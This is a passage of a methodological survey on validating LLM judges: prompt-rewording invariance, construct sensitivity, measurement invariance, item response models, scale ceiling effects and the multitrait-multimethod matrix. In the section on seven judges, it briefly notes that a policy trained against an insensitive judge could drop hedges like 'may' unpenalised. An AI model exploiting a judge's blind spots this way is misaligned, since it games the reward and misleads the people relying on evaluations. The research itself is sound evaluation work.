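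Researchers disagree about how much rewording a judge should withstand. Choi and colleagues test stability by misspelling a few words in the prompt, adding line breaks, and replacing verbs and adjectives with synonyms. Beyond these small edits, they say, rewriting whole sentences or reordering the rubric would "effectively constitute a new measurement instrument", which researchers should test separately for stability. Subasic and colleagues are stricter. They say people expect equivalent instructions in annotation guidelines to yield consistent judgments, and that judges which replace human evaluators "must satisfy this same invariance property".

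Choi and colleagues justify their limit by citing evidence that larger reformulations substantially change what language models produce. That justifies checking each new prompt, but it is a poor reason to excuse disagreement between prompts. Excusing it would bring back operationalism, under which no judge could fail a test of rewording. The definition above avoids this because it depends on the correct verdict rather than the judge's reaction.

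The two positions are compatible if "new instrument" only means that old evidence doesn't carry over automatically. Each full formulation of a policy would then need its own checks, but if two formulations gave opposite verdicts on a clear-cut case, at least one verdict would still be wrong.

The stricter view is unreasonable if it requires perfect stability, because people don't achieve that either. Subasic and colleagues cite a study by Benikova, Biemann and Reznicek in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement among annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The annotators had confirmed that the task was the same. It would be fairer to require that rewording change a judge's verdicts no more than it changes those of the people the judge replaces.

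Subasic and colleagues also explain why rewording might affect a reader who understands both versions. In formal semantics, sentences that are true under the same conditions have the same meaning. But people draw further conclusions from how someone phrases a request. A reader asked whether a reply is "clear and easy to comprehend" may infer that ease is in doubt and so apply a higher standard. The author's choice of standard determines whether that inference changes the correct verdict.

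Kishore makes this choice an explicit step. After fixing the rubric, the researcher decides which prompts are acceptable ways of presenting it. These prompts should differ in ways irrelevant to the construct, such as the order of the descriptors, the role given to the model and the output format. Kishore therefore treats reordering the rubric as ordinary variation, whereas Choi and colleagues treat it as creating a new instrument. Kishore warns that using prompts that alter the rubric makes a judge look less dependable than it is, and that using near-identical prompts hides a real dependence on wording. The ratings in Kishore's tutorial are simulated, so they illustrate the procedure but don't show how real judges behave.

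### Invariance and sensitivity

*JudgeSense* (2026) is a benchmark of 880 items, each presented under two instructions that differ only in wording. Its score is the share of items on which a judge gives the same decision both times. A judge that gives the same wrong decision under both wordings for every item scores a perfect 1.0. This is intentional, because the benchmark treats stability and correctness as separate questions, but it means that a judge that ignores its input can also get a perfect score.

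Chen and colleagues therefore report two numbers:

- invariance, S, is the probability that the verdict stays the same after a construct-preserving edit;
- construct sensitivity, R, is the probability that the verdict changes after a construct-changing edit.

Suppose a tester applies 100 preserving edits and 100 changing edits. A judge that keeps its verdict on 95 of the preserving edits and changes it on 32 of the changing edits has stability S = 0.95 and sensitivity R = 0.32. A judge that always replies "safe" has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Neither score limits the other, so a judge's sensitivity can rise, fall or stay the same when its stability improves.

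Averaging the two would hide the problem. With equal weights, the judge whose verdict never changes and the judge whose verdict always changes both score 0.50. If S gets 90% of the weight, the judge that always replies "safe" scores 0.90, higher than the working judge in the example (0.89).

R and S also trade off. When a judge grades each text and a rule turns the grades into verdicts, making the rule respond to smaller differences catches more real changes but also more irrelevant ones. Comparing two judges' R is therefore fair only if their S is similar. Chen and colleagues asked every judge for a grade, applied the cut-off themselves, and compared the judges at settings where S was at least 0.90.

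For edits to an instruction, R should be calculated only over the items whose correct verdict changes. If replacing "must not" with "should avoid" changes the correct verdict on only 20 of 100 items, a perfect judge changes 20 verdicts. Its R should be 1.00, but dividing by all 100 items would give 0.20. To identify the items that should change, the tester needs correct verdicts under both instructions, which takes considerably more work than certifying a paraphrase.

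### Seven judges and the missing hedge

Chen and colleagues' construct was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They edited claims to overreach in two ways. Scope edits widened what a claim covered, for example from one river basin to all basins or from "some" to "all". Strength edits kept the same coverage but made the claim firmer, by removing a hedge such as "may", dropping the conditions of the experiment, or adding a word such as "substantially". For comparison, they also made edits that changed only the formatting, formality or clause order.

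The three annotators saw each pair of sentences in random order alongside the evidence, without knowing which sentence had been edited. They marked which sentence, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported. An edit was included in the test only if the majority answer matched its intended effect. That left 246 construct-changing and 96 construct-preserving pairs for an experiment with seven judges across four domains.

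| Judge | S | R | R, scope edits | R, strength edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
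| Mean | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5 percent of the edits that should have made no difference, but changed it on only 31.9 percent of the edits that should have changed it. They were somewhat sensitive to the construct, since they changed their verdicts almost six times as often after a real change as after an irrelevant one. But a test of stability alone would have ranked Llama 4 Scout joint first, even though that model missed more than nine in ten of the real changes.

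The S figures are probably too favorable. Length is one of the best-known influences on judges, but both kinds of edit that lengthened sentences without meaning to change the claim fell below the agreement bar and were left out of the test. The R figures may be somewhat too low, because a change can affect a judge's assessment without changing its verdict if its grades are coarse. Grades also vary by chance, and Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its exact grade on the same item only 41 percent of the time. But this noise would affect relevant and irrelevant edits alike, and Haiku changed its verdict on just 8 percent of the irrelevant ones, so noise can't explain most of its sensitivity to the relevant ones. All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, and the results may not hold for the strongest models.

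The judges reacted to scope edits more often than to strength edits, by 12.1 percentage points on average (95 percent interval 5.2 to 18.9). All seven judges showed a gap in this direction, although for Llama 4 Scout it was only 0.3 points. Chen and colleagues had stated before the experiment that a gap below 10 points would refute their prediction, and the average gap exceeded that threshold by only 2.1 points.

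The type of edit mattered at least as much as whether it changed scope or strength. Judges detected a stronger quantifier 44.5 percent of the time and a missing hedge 21.0 percent of the time. They detected a missing condition, which counts as a strength edit, more often than two of the four kinds of scope edit. Grouping edits by whether they changed an explicit marker of scope or a word expressing degree or possibility explained the differences slightly better. Under either grouping, a policy trained against such a judge could drop "may" from its claims, usually without penalty.

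Such a weakness can go unnoticed if the benchmarks used to validate judges don't require much attention to content. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. On four public sets of paired answers, these classifiers chose the preferred answer 55 to 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They did best on the human votes in MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7 percent of the time.

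These results make agreement with the labels weaker evidence. They don't prove that the labels are wrong, since voters may prefer longer answers for good reasons. A judge could match 65 percent of the MT-Bench votes using surface features alone. Matching 85 percent would require more, but a judge that did so might still overlook a missing hedge.

### Reversing the criterion

A direct test of whether a judge is sensitive to the instruction is to reverse the criterion and keep the answer the same. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had reason to try this because classifiers they had trained could predict a judge's verdicts well from the rubric alone. This could mean that the judge was reacting to the rubric's phrasing, or that some criteria were harder to meet. If difficulty were the whole explanation, reversing a criterion should still reverse the verdict.

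The language model Mistral-7B reversed one criterion for each of 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health questions with criteria written by clinicians. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then assessed the same answers under both the original and reversed criteria. It switched its verdict as required in 16.8 percent of cases when the answers came from the model Gemma and in 32.2 percent when they came from LLaMA.

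In nearly all the failures, the judge said that the answer violated both versions of the criterion. This happened in 82.4 percent of cases for Gemma's answers and 64.7 percent for LLaMA's, while the judge said that the answer satisfied both versions in only 0.8 and 3.1 percent. A strong tendency to answer "violated" would produce this pattern, but so would a flaw in the reversed criteria. Suppose the original is "tells the user to see a doctor" and the reversed version is "tells the user not to see a doctor". An answer that never mentions doctors violates both, and the judge would be right to say so. Only a strict negation, "does not tell the user to see a doctor", guarantees that exactly one version is satisfied.

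Bagaria and colleagues inspected the reversed criteria by hand but don't report how many were strict negations, so the share of genuine errors is unknown. They also sampled the model's replies at a temperature of 1.0, which makes replies vary from run to run, and did not measure how often the verdict changed when the input stayed the same. Their judge was a small, older model. The more recent judges that Weng and colleagues tested did respond to a loosened policy, almost always in the right direction.

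In a companion experiment that kept the criterion fixed, Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it, which gave 493 usable pairs. The judge got both right in 37.7 percent of pairs and both wrong in 17.8 percent, and gave the two answers the same verdict in the rest. It accepted 59 percent of the answers written to satisfy the criterion and 40 percent of those written to violate it. On these figures, the judge separated the two groups only weakly, though some answers may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, since a small model wrote them.

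R gives credit for the pairs with two wrong verdicts, because it counts every change of verdict after a construct-changing edit. This judge would therefore score 0.56 on R, although it changed its verdict in the right direction in only 0.38 of the pairs.

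## Measurement invariance: levels, tests and results for judges

Suppose the law firm's judge scores letters from 1 to 5 instead of answering yes or no, and the average score falls from 3.8 to 3.2 after the firm rewords the prompt. The new prompt may have made the judge score more harshly or respond to something other than clarity, or the second batch of letters may have been worse. Psychologists face the same problem when one group does worse than another on an exam, and they use the idea of measurement invariance to distinguish between the explanations.

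Scores are invariant if

P(score | construct, framing) = P(score | construct).

Measurement invariance means that once you know how clear a letter is, knowing the framing doesn't help you predict its score. *Score-Based Tests of Differential Item Functioning in the Two-Parameter Model* (Wang, Strobl and colleagues, 2016) credits this definition to a 1989 article by Mellenbergh. In 1993, Meredith worked out what it implies for factor models. The definition allows for random error. A letter may get a 4 on one run and a 3 on the next, as long as this happens equally often under both prompts.

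Invariance, like stability, does not prove validity, since a judge that gives every letter a 3 satisfies the definition. But scores are freely comparable across framings only if invariance holds.

In an exam, test-takers from different groups answer a set of items. For a judge, the answers it scores correspond to the test-takers, the criteria to the items, and the framings to the groups. The firm might have its judge score each letter on three criteria (everyday words, short sentences, explained legal terms) under both prompts. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation from the University of Washington, also treats prompts as groups, but its test-takers are five language models that perform tasks under 6,005 prompt configurations. In that setting, a new prompt can change both the difficulty of a task and the ability of the model, so the two are hard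 to separate. Judging is simpler in this respect, because rewording the judge's instructions doesn't change the letter.

### Four levels of invariance

The usual tests rely on a factor model, which splits each score into parts:

score = intercept + loading × construct + error.

Every criterion has its own intercept and loading under each framing. The intercept is the criterion's average score for answers at a reference level of the construct, usually 0. The loading is how many points the score rises when the construct rises by one unit. The error covers everything else that affects the score. Researchers ask how much of this model stays the same when the framing changes. They distinguish four levels of invariance, each adding a requirement to the one before.

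| Level | What must match across framings | What it permits researchers to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which criteria reflect the construct | The general structure, but no scores |
| Metric | The loadings | Differences between answers, when each difference comes from a single framing |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Average scores, including one answer's score under A with another's under B |
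| Strict | The error variances | The spread of scores, and how often an answer reaches a threshold |

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes metric invariance as the level at which the loadings are equal but the intercepts and noise may differ. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), differences between group means can't be interpreted until researchers have also shown scalar invariance. For ratings in ordered categories, the equivalent of scalar invariance is matching thresholds between neighboring ratings.

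Researchers often stop at the scalar level because error variance doesn't affect averages. It does affect individual decisions, however. Suppose a letter has an expected score of 3.2 and the pass mark is 3.5. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.3, the letter passes 16 percent of the time. If a new framing doubles the standard deviation to 0.6, it passes 31 percent of the time, although its average score is still 3.2.

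### An invented example

The table gives a hypothetical example with one criterion and three framings. Framing A has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 1. Framing B differs from A only in its intercept, which is 2.4, and framing C only in its loading, which is 0.5. One answer has a value of 0 on the construct, and a better answer has a value of 1. The table omits random error.

| Framing | Answer at 0 | Answer at 1 | Difference |
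|---|---|---|---|
| A (intercept 3, loading 1) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| B (intercept 2.4, loading 1) | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| C (intercept 3, loading 0.5) | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The better answer scores higher under every framing, so a developer who uses one framing throughout gets the right order. The differences between answers' scores stay the same from framing A to framing B but change from A to C. The scores themselves change in both cases.

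Comparing scores from different framings can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a developer scored last year's model under framing A and scores this year's under framing B. The old model's answers average 0.5 on the construct and score 3.5. The new model's answers are better, averaging 1, but score only 3.4.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) makes the same distinction when it simulates faulty judges. A constant bias cancels when a judge compares two groups, but a bias that affects only one group doesn't. B's harshness is constant if B scores both models, but it becomes a bias against the new model if A scores the old one. The developer can correct this by adding 0.6 to each of B's scores.

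Adding a constant to C's scores can't make them all match A's. Adding 0.5 corrects the score for the answer at 1 but raises the answer at 0 to 3.5. The intercepts of A and C match only because the reference level is 0. For a poor answer at −2, A gives 1 and C gives 2, so C scores poor answers higher than A does and good answers lower. The developer would have to stretch C's scores as well as shift them.

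Stretching doesn't restore the precision that C loses. If each score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, scoring the two answers once each under A puts them in the right order 92 percent of the time. Under C, this falls to 76 percent because the gap between their scores is smaller while the noise is the same.

### Scoring the same answers twice

The standard tests compare separate groups of people. Developers can imitate this by scoring a different batch of answers under each framing, but the batches may differ. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports this problem in an audit of how language models decide on applications in hiring, lending and triage. The wording of the instruction at first seemed to change how the models treated racial groups, but the mix of applications had produced the apparent effect. When the researchers compared only applications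 that had appeared under both wordings, the two estimates of the effect shrank to −0.01 and −0.02, with intervals that included zero. A new run, in which every application had the same quota of groups, also gave estimates close to zero.

Scoring the same answers under both framings removes this problem, but it violates the standard tests' assumption that the groups are independent. A clear letter tends to score well under both prompts, and a letter with one odd Latin phrase may lose a point on the everyday-words criterion both times. The analysis therefore needs a repeated-measures model, which gives each framing its own version of the construct and allows correlations between the two versions and between the errors for the same criterion.

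Treating paired scores as independent normally overstates the uncertainty of a difference, according to the documentation for causalfragility-lab's *aiDIF*, a software package for finding unfair items in exams that AI systems score. If two intercepts each have a standard error of 0.10 and the estimates correlate at 0.8, the standard error of the difference is about 0.06. An analysis that assumes independence would put it at 0.14 and could miss a real shift of 0.2.

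The repeated design also makes it possible to answer two questions that separate batches leave open. The first is whether the framings rank the letters the same way. Two prompts can have identical loadings and intercepts on all three criteria and still measure somewhat different attributes, which is detectable only if some letters are scored under both prompts. In the repeated model, this difference appears as a correlation clearly below 1 between the two versions of the construct.

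A prompt may also have become harsher across the board. If the intercepts of all three criteria fall by 0.6 and the two prompts scored different letters, the data look exactly as they would if the second batch of letters were worse. Scoring the same letters with both prompts rules out that explanation, so long as the rewording preserved the construct.

These tests require scores on several criteria, because a single overall score provides too little data to estimate the model. With one score under each of two framings, the analyst observes five quantities, namely two means, two variances and one covariance. Even if the construct's mean is set to 0 and its variance to 1 by convention, the model has seven unknowns: an intercept, a loading and an error variance for each framing, and the correlation between the two versions of the construct. If the overall scores agree less well than the developer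 expected, the cause could be a weaker loading, more noise or a change of construct, and the analyst can't tell which from these five quantities.

With three criteria under each of two framings, the observed quantities grow to 27 (six averages, six variances and fifteen covariances), while the unknowns grow only to 22 (six intercepts, six loadings, six error variances, three correlations between errors and one between the versions of the construct). The model is testable because there are five more observed quantities than unknowns. However, the criteria must provide separate information, and a halo effect can make the three scores little more than copies of one impression.

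### Item response models

The factor model treats scores as continuous, but many judges reply "Yes" or "No", or choose a whole number from 1 to 5. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, models the probability of each reply instead. In the two-parameter model that Wang, Strobl and colleagues use, the probability p that an item gets a "Yes" follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = α × construct + β.

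The discrimination, α, corresponds to the loading, and β to the intercept. Wang, Strobl and colleagues show that the two kinds of model are closely related. If an unobserved continuous score follows the factor model and the reply is "Yes" whenever that score passes a threshold, the result is an item response model with a slightly different curve.

Differential item functioning (DIF) means that an item behaves differently for two groups at the same level of the construct. For a judge, it means that equally good answers have different chances of a "Yes" on the same criterion under two framings. Suppose a criterion has α = 1 and β = 0. A rewording that lowers β to −0.6 reduces the chance of "Yes" at every level, which psychologists call uniform DIF. The chance falls from 50 to 35 percent for an answer at 0 on the construct, and from 95 to 92 percent for an answer at 3. If the rewording instead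 halves α, the curves cross, which is non-uniform DIF. The chance rises from 12 to 27 percent for an answer at −2 and falls from 88 to 73 percent for an answer at 2. The two cases correspond to framings B and C.

For ratings with several steps, one common choice is the many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it to ratings of summaries, once for human raters and once for language models. The log-odds that a rating is c + 1 rather than c are

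quality of the summary − severity of the rater − difficulty of the criterion − threshold for that step.

Treating framings as raters in the model would give each prompt a single number for its harshness. The model assumes this harshness is the same for every answer and has no separate loading for each prompt, so it would describe B well and C badly. It doesn't assume that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that leaderboards make that assumption whenever they average ratings. The resulting errors can reverse an estimated effect, and collecting more ratings doesn't remove them.

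Severity can change even when the prompt stays the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared successive versions of the models that graded its essays. In all five comparisons, severity changed by more than chance would explain, and the largest change was 133 points out of 1,000. A developer who corrects for a harsh prompt therefore has to repeat the correction when the provider updates the model.

### How researchers decide whether invariance holds

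To test invariance, researchers fit a sequence of models. The first lets the intercepts and loadings differ between groups, the second forces the loadings to be equal, and the third also forces the intercepts to be equal. If a restriction makes the model fit the data much worse, invariance fails at that level. To decide whether the worse fit is more than chance, researchers most often use the likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the data are with and without the restriction.

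With enough data, this test rejects restrictions that are nearly true. Suppose a firm scores 10,000 letters under two prompts, and the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. An average shift of 0.02 points would be four standard errors from zero, but hardly any decision would depend on it. Many researchers therefore look at changes in fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with one in which the items are unrelated, and a perfect score is 1. The RMSEA measures misfit relative to the model's complexity. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025), a questionnaire study of problematic AI use, applies the usual convention, which accepts a restriction if the CFI falls by no more than 0.010 and the RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015.

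The two approaches can give different results on the same data. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) had a language model fill in a questionnaire as simulated men and women, then tested for invariance across gender.

| Model | Chi-square (degrees of freedom) | CFI |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | 1114.49 (520) | 0.954 |
| Metric | 1151.36 (539) | 0.953 |
| Scalar | 1423.97 (558) | 0.932 |
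| Strict | 1455.27 (583) | 0.931 |

Making the loadings equal lowered the CFI by only 0.001, so the metric model meets the conventional criterion. But the chi-square rose by 36.87 for 19 extra degrees of freedom, so an ordinary likelihood-ratio test would reject equal loadings at the 1 percent level. Making the intercepts equal lowered the CFI by 0.021, twice the permitted amount. The strict model fitted almost as well as the scalar one, but this doesn't establish strict invariance, because the strict model also requires equal intercepts. The researchers acknowledged only "limited evidence for scalar invariance" and still counted their hypothesis as supported.

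For a judge, an effect size in points is easier to interpret than either statistic. It measures how much an answer's expected score changes with the framing when the level of the construct is held fixed. A developer can compare it with the gap between two models' scores or the distance to a pass mark.

Any such estimate needs a fixed reference. In exams, researchers put two groups on a common scale using anchor items, which they assume work the same way in both groups. The aiDIF package estimates the link between two scales by assuming that most items are free of the effect under study. If a new framing makes every criterion harsher by the same amount, a method of this kind treats the change as part of the link and does not flag it. Scoring identical answers under each framing provides a better anchor, because the answers stay constant.

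Developers can also include answers whose quality they already know. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges rated answers known to be correct and answers known to be wrong, with and without sight of the benchmark's correct answer. Two known points are enough to draw a line, so this method works even for a single overall score. Suppose the correct and wrong answers average 4.5 and 1.5 under one prompt and 3.8 and 2.2 under another. The second prompt has then compressed the scale to about half. However, we learn little from flawless and hopeless answers about how a prompt affects ratings of the ones in between.

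It is easier to detect that invariance fails than to find where. Wang, Strobl and colleagues quote the psychometrician Roger Millsap's view that locating a violation is one of the major unsolved problems in the field. Their own tests fit one model to all respondents, then order the respondents by another variable, such as age. The model's errors fluctuate around zero if it holds for everyone, but start to fall mostly on one side of zero at the age where it stops holding. For a judge, the ordering variable could be answer length, and the test would then show whether a criterion works differently for answers above a certain length.

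### Seven judges and four versions of a prompt

Choi and colleagues applied item response theory directly to judges. Their seven judges included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes each of Qwen3 and Llama 4. The judges rated news summaries (SummEval), replies in a conversation (TopicalChat), chatbot answers (HelpSteer-2) and generated images (VIEScore). Each prompt came in four versions, the original and three with small edits (one each for misspellings, line breaks and synonyms).

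For each criterion, the researchers fitted a graded response model. The probability that version p of the prompt gives answer j a rating of k or more is

P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p (θ_j − β_pk))).

Here θ_j is the quality of answer j, α_p is the discrimination of prompt version p, and β_pk is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a score of at least k under that version. Choi and colleagues use the prompt versions as items, whereas the scheme above uses the criteria.

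They derive two measures from the model. The first, C_V, is meant to capture consistency across the versions. For each version, they calculate how much the estimated quality varies among answers with the same rating, then average over the ratings. C_V is the standard deviation of this average across the four versions, divided by its mean. They accept values up to 0.10. The second, ρ, is the share of the variance in estimated quality that doesn't come from uncertainty in the estimates, and they require at least 0.70.

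Most judges failed on at least one criterion. On SummEval, the most stable of the four datasets, 9 of the 28 combinations of judge and criterion met both standards. None of the 42 combinations for images did, and their C_V ranged from 0.16 to 1.32. However, ρ was between 0.80 and 0.96 for images, higher than for most of the text criteria. A judge can therefore separate good images from bad ones with little uncertainty, according to the model, and still use the ratings differently when someone adds a few line breaks to the prompt. ρ was lowest, between 0.34 and 0.53, for the understandability of conversational replies, which the judges could score only as 0 or 1.

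The paper describes its results somewhat more favorably than its numbers support. It puts C_V for text "generally" below 0.30, but GPT-4o-mini reached 0.92 on the factual consistency of summaries and Gemini reached 1.08 on the complexity of chatbot answers. It also says that larger models are consistently more stable on text. This holds for Qwen3 on SummEval, but on HelpSteer-2 the larger Qwen3 was less stable than the smaller one on helpfulness (C_V of 0.37 against 0.27), coherence (0.78 against 0.21) and verbosity (0.74 against 0.20).

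The model uses the same θ_j for all four versions, so it assumes that they measure one quality, and the analysis never tests that assumption. Choi and colleagues present the shared θ_j as a strength because it lets the four versions act as repeated measurements of one quantity. But if the version with synonyms made a judge respond to something else, the model could represent this only as lower discrimination for that version, which would then look like a noisy measure of the same quality. Researchers could test the assumption by fitting a model in which each version has its own quality and checking whether the correlations between those qualities fall below 1. The data would support this comparison because they include several criteria for every answer.

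C_V also can't detect a uniform shift in ratings. Suppose the misspelled prompt lowers every rating by one point, so that answers rated 3, 4 and 5 now get 2, 3 and 4. The same answers still share a rating, so the variation within each group is unchanged. C_V is therefore zero, and the judge counts as perfectly consistent despite being a full point harsher. The change would appear in the thresholds β_pk, which Choi and colleagues estimate but set aside because thresholds can't be compared between judges that use different parts of the scale. That is a good reason not to compare thresholds between judges, but it applies less to a single judge given four versions of one prompt, where the thresholds would reveal a shift in leniency.

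Some of the instability may come from confusing prompts. In the HelpSteer-2 prompt, the synonym used for "consistent" was "coherent" and the one for "sophisticated" was "complex", although coherence and complexity are already criteria in that prompt. The SummEval prompt, as printed in the paper's appendix, asks for ratings from 1 to 3 in its instructions but from 1 to 5 in its answer format.

Choi and colleagues also tried to improve the judges on TopicalChat. Based on the averages in their conference slides, more detailed definitions of the criteria lowered the mean C_V across the seven judges from 0.22 to 0.16. Also asking the judges to reason first brought no further gain on average (0.17), and GPT-4o-mini became much less consistent. With a 5-point scale, Gemini's ρ rose from 0.81 to 0.92 on the three criteria that can be compared. The full averages show a larger rise, from 0.71 to 0.92,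 because the first includes two yes-or-no criteria that the second leaves out.

Choi and colleagues also compared the judges with human raters. For text, estimated quality rose steadily with the human scores, and they conclude that judges and people measure the same construct on different scales. For images the pattern was irregular, and they suspect that the judges evaluate something else. The conclusion about text is harder to accept than the one about images. The judges' correlations with human scores on text were only 0.2 to 0.5, which means the two sets of scores shared 4 to 25 percent of their variance, so the judges could well be measuring a different construct there too.

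### When scores hit the end of the scale

The limits of a rating scale can make an unbiased judge look biased. Suppose a reworded prompt makes a judge one point harsher toward everyone. The average score for one group of students' essays falls from 4 to 3, while another group's essays, which already had the lowest possible score of 1, stay there. The rewording seems to have penalised only the first group, although the judge's underlying standard moved equally for both.

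The same mechanism can make a shift in the intercept look like a change in the loading. If a change of prompt makes the judge one point more lenient, answers that scored 3, 4 and 5 should move to 4, 5 and 6. The scale stops at 5, so the last two tie. The criterion then separates good answers less well, so its estimated loading changes and the test rejects metric invariance.

*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) shows how readily this happens. The paper offers a test for interactions, where the effect of one attribute on a model's answers depends on another attribute. To check the test, the researchers built data in which the underlying effects only added up, then rounded each value to the nearest valid answer and clipped it to the ends of the scale. A test at the 5 percent level should flag about 5 percent of data sets without interactions, but this one flagged more in 19 of 20 settings. The researchers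 consider these flags correct because the rounded answers do contain interactions, even though the underlying scores do not.

*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether chatbots encourage users to form one-sided emotional attachments to them, repeated all its preregistered statistical tests with a second judge. The two judges ranked the chatbots almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.98), but the second judge hardly ever gave a 0. It scored replies as neutral that the first judge had scored as keeping a healthy distance, and the average for the control conversations rose from 0.289 to 1.207.

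Every registered test subtracted the control score from the treatment score, so a higher control score shrank the effects. In one family of 24 tests, 22 were significant under the first judge and 12 under the second. The direction of the effect differed between the judges in seven of the 24. Effects shrank most for the chatbots with the lowest control scores, which were Claude models, and turned negative on all three dimensions under the second judge.

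A judge that never gives a 0 can reverse an effect instead of just weakening it. In an invented example, 60 percent of replies in the control condition deserve 0 and 40 percent deserve 2, for an average of 0.8. In the treatment condition all replies deserve 1, so the effect is +0.2. A judge that never scores below 1 raises the control average to 1.4 and leaves the treatment average at 1.0. The effect is now −0.4, even though this judge never ranks a worse reply above a better one. In *CoMPASS* the cause was a change of judge, but a prompt that discourages a judge from using 0 would do the same.

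Analysts can check for such effects by counting how many scores lie at each end of the scale, or by using an item response model, which predicts small changes near the ends. They can also use a Tobit model, which treats a score at the limit as "at least this high" or "at most this low". *The As-If Machine* (2026) used one on people's answers to attitude questions. In one of its studies, the treatment had pushed 7 to 11 percent more of the participants to the top of the scale, and the Tobit model gave larger effect estimates than an ordinary regression, which had understated the effects.

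But the ends of the scale don't explain every apparent bias. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined how a previous score affects the score a judge gives. Scores shifted downward, and more so for answers near the top of the scale, as a ceiling effect would predict. Excluding the cases near the top still left an average drop of 0.227 points (95 percent interval 0.098 to 0.343). After adjustment, the size of the shift had almost no relation to the distance from the ceiling.

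### Does invariance ask too much?

Researchers who compare countries have argued for years about how seriously to take failed tests of invariance. In *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes* (2021), Welzel and colleagues argue that much of the failure is a mathematical effect of closed scales. When a country's average lies near the end of such a scale, its answers have little room to vary, so the correlations between questions shrink even if people there understand every question the same way as people elsewhere. They add that values can form an index even if they don't correlate within a country. They regard an index as sound if its national averages relate to other facts about countries as theory predicts, regardless of the factor model's results.

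Meuleman and colleagues replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*. They point out that factor models for ordered categories already exist and can recover strong relations between questions even near the end of a scale. They find too little theoretical reason to treat values as an index, and note that doing so makes an instrument harder to validate. They also don't accept that plausible correlations with other variables show that the averages are comparable, since biased averages can produce plausible correlations too.

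Invariance is hard to achieve. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) points out that questionnaires often fail the tests even with human respondents, and for that reason rejects them as a measure of how well language models imitate personalities. This difficulty is a reason not to reject a judge automatically when it fails a test. But it's a poor reason to skip the tests, because a developer who moves scores between framings still relies on invariance.

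Part of Welzel and colleagues' argument also does not apply when a judge scores the same answers under both framings. National samples can differ in their true averages, which pushes some samples' scores against the end of the scale. The same answers have the same true average under both framings, so if scores crowd at the top under only one, the framing caused it. The developer has then found a real change in leniency, even if it first appears in the factor model as a change in the loadings.

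Their defence of indexes applies better here, because a rubric's total score can also be an index. If a rubric awards points for citing a source, greeting the customer and staying under 200 words, a factor model would fit badly, but the poor fit would not be evidence about the framing. The developer can still compare the scores on each criterion under the two prompts.

Many users of scores need only part of what strict invariance guarantees, which also makes the argument less stark. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) measured the cultural values of twenty language models by asking them to choose between two defensible courses of action. The models' ranking stayed largely the same across roles, topics, languages and sampling temperatures, but their absolute scores moved by more than 20 percent of the scale. These models were answering questions rather than scoring answers,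 but the two judges in *CoMPASS* also produced a stable ranking and unstable absolute scores. *GYROval* recommends publishing each score with the mix of questions that produced it. For a judge, the equivalent would be publishing the full prompt with every score.

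## The multitrait-multimethod matrix: do separate criteria stay separate?

A developer who scores answers on five criteria expects five separate pieces of information. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric in these terms, saying its criteria should form "mutually independent units". But a judge's five scores may all reflect one overall impression of the answer. Tests of invariance can miss this, because such scores can have the same loadings and intercepts under every framing. Psychologists have had a way to check for it since 1959, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

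### What the matrix compares

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, ask for two kinds of evidence. Convergent validity means that different methods agree when they measure the same trait. Discriminant validity means that measures of different traits are distinguishable, even when they use the same method. A test of anxiety lacks discriminant validity if it correlates too strongly with a test of ambition. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describes the matrix as partly an attempt to give researchers the practical procedure that Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network lacked.

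Campbell and Fiske treat every score as the joint product of a trait and a method. To separate the two, researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and correlate every score with every other. For a prompted reward model, the criteria are the traits, the framings are the methods, and the answers take the place of the people. Suppose the law firm's judge scores 500 letters for accuracy and tone under framing A, and again under framing B. Each letter then has four scores, which give six correlations of three kinds:

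- the same criterion under different framings, such as accuracy under A with accuracy under B;
- different criteria under the same framing, such as accuracy and tone under A;
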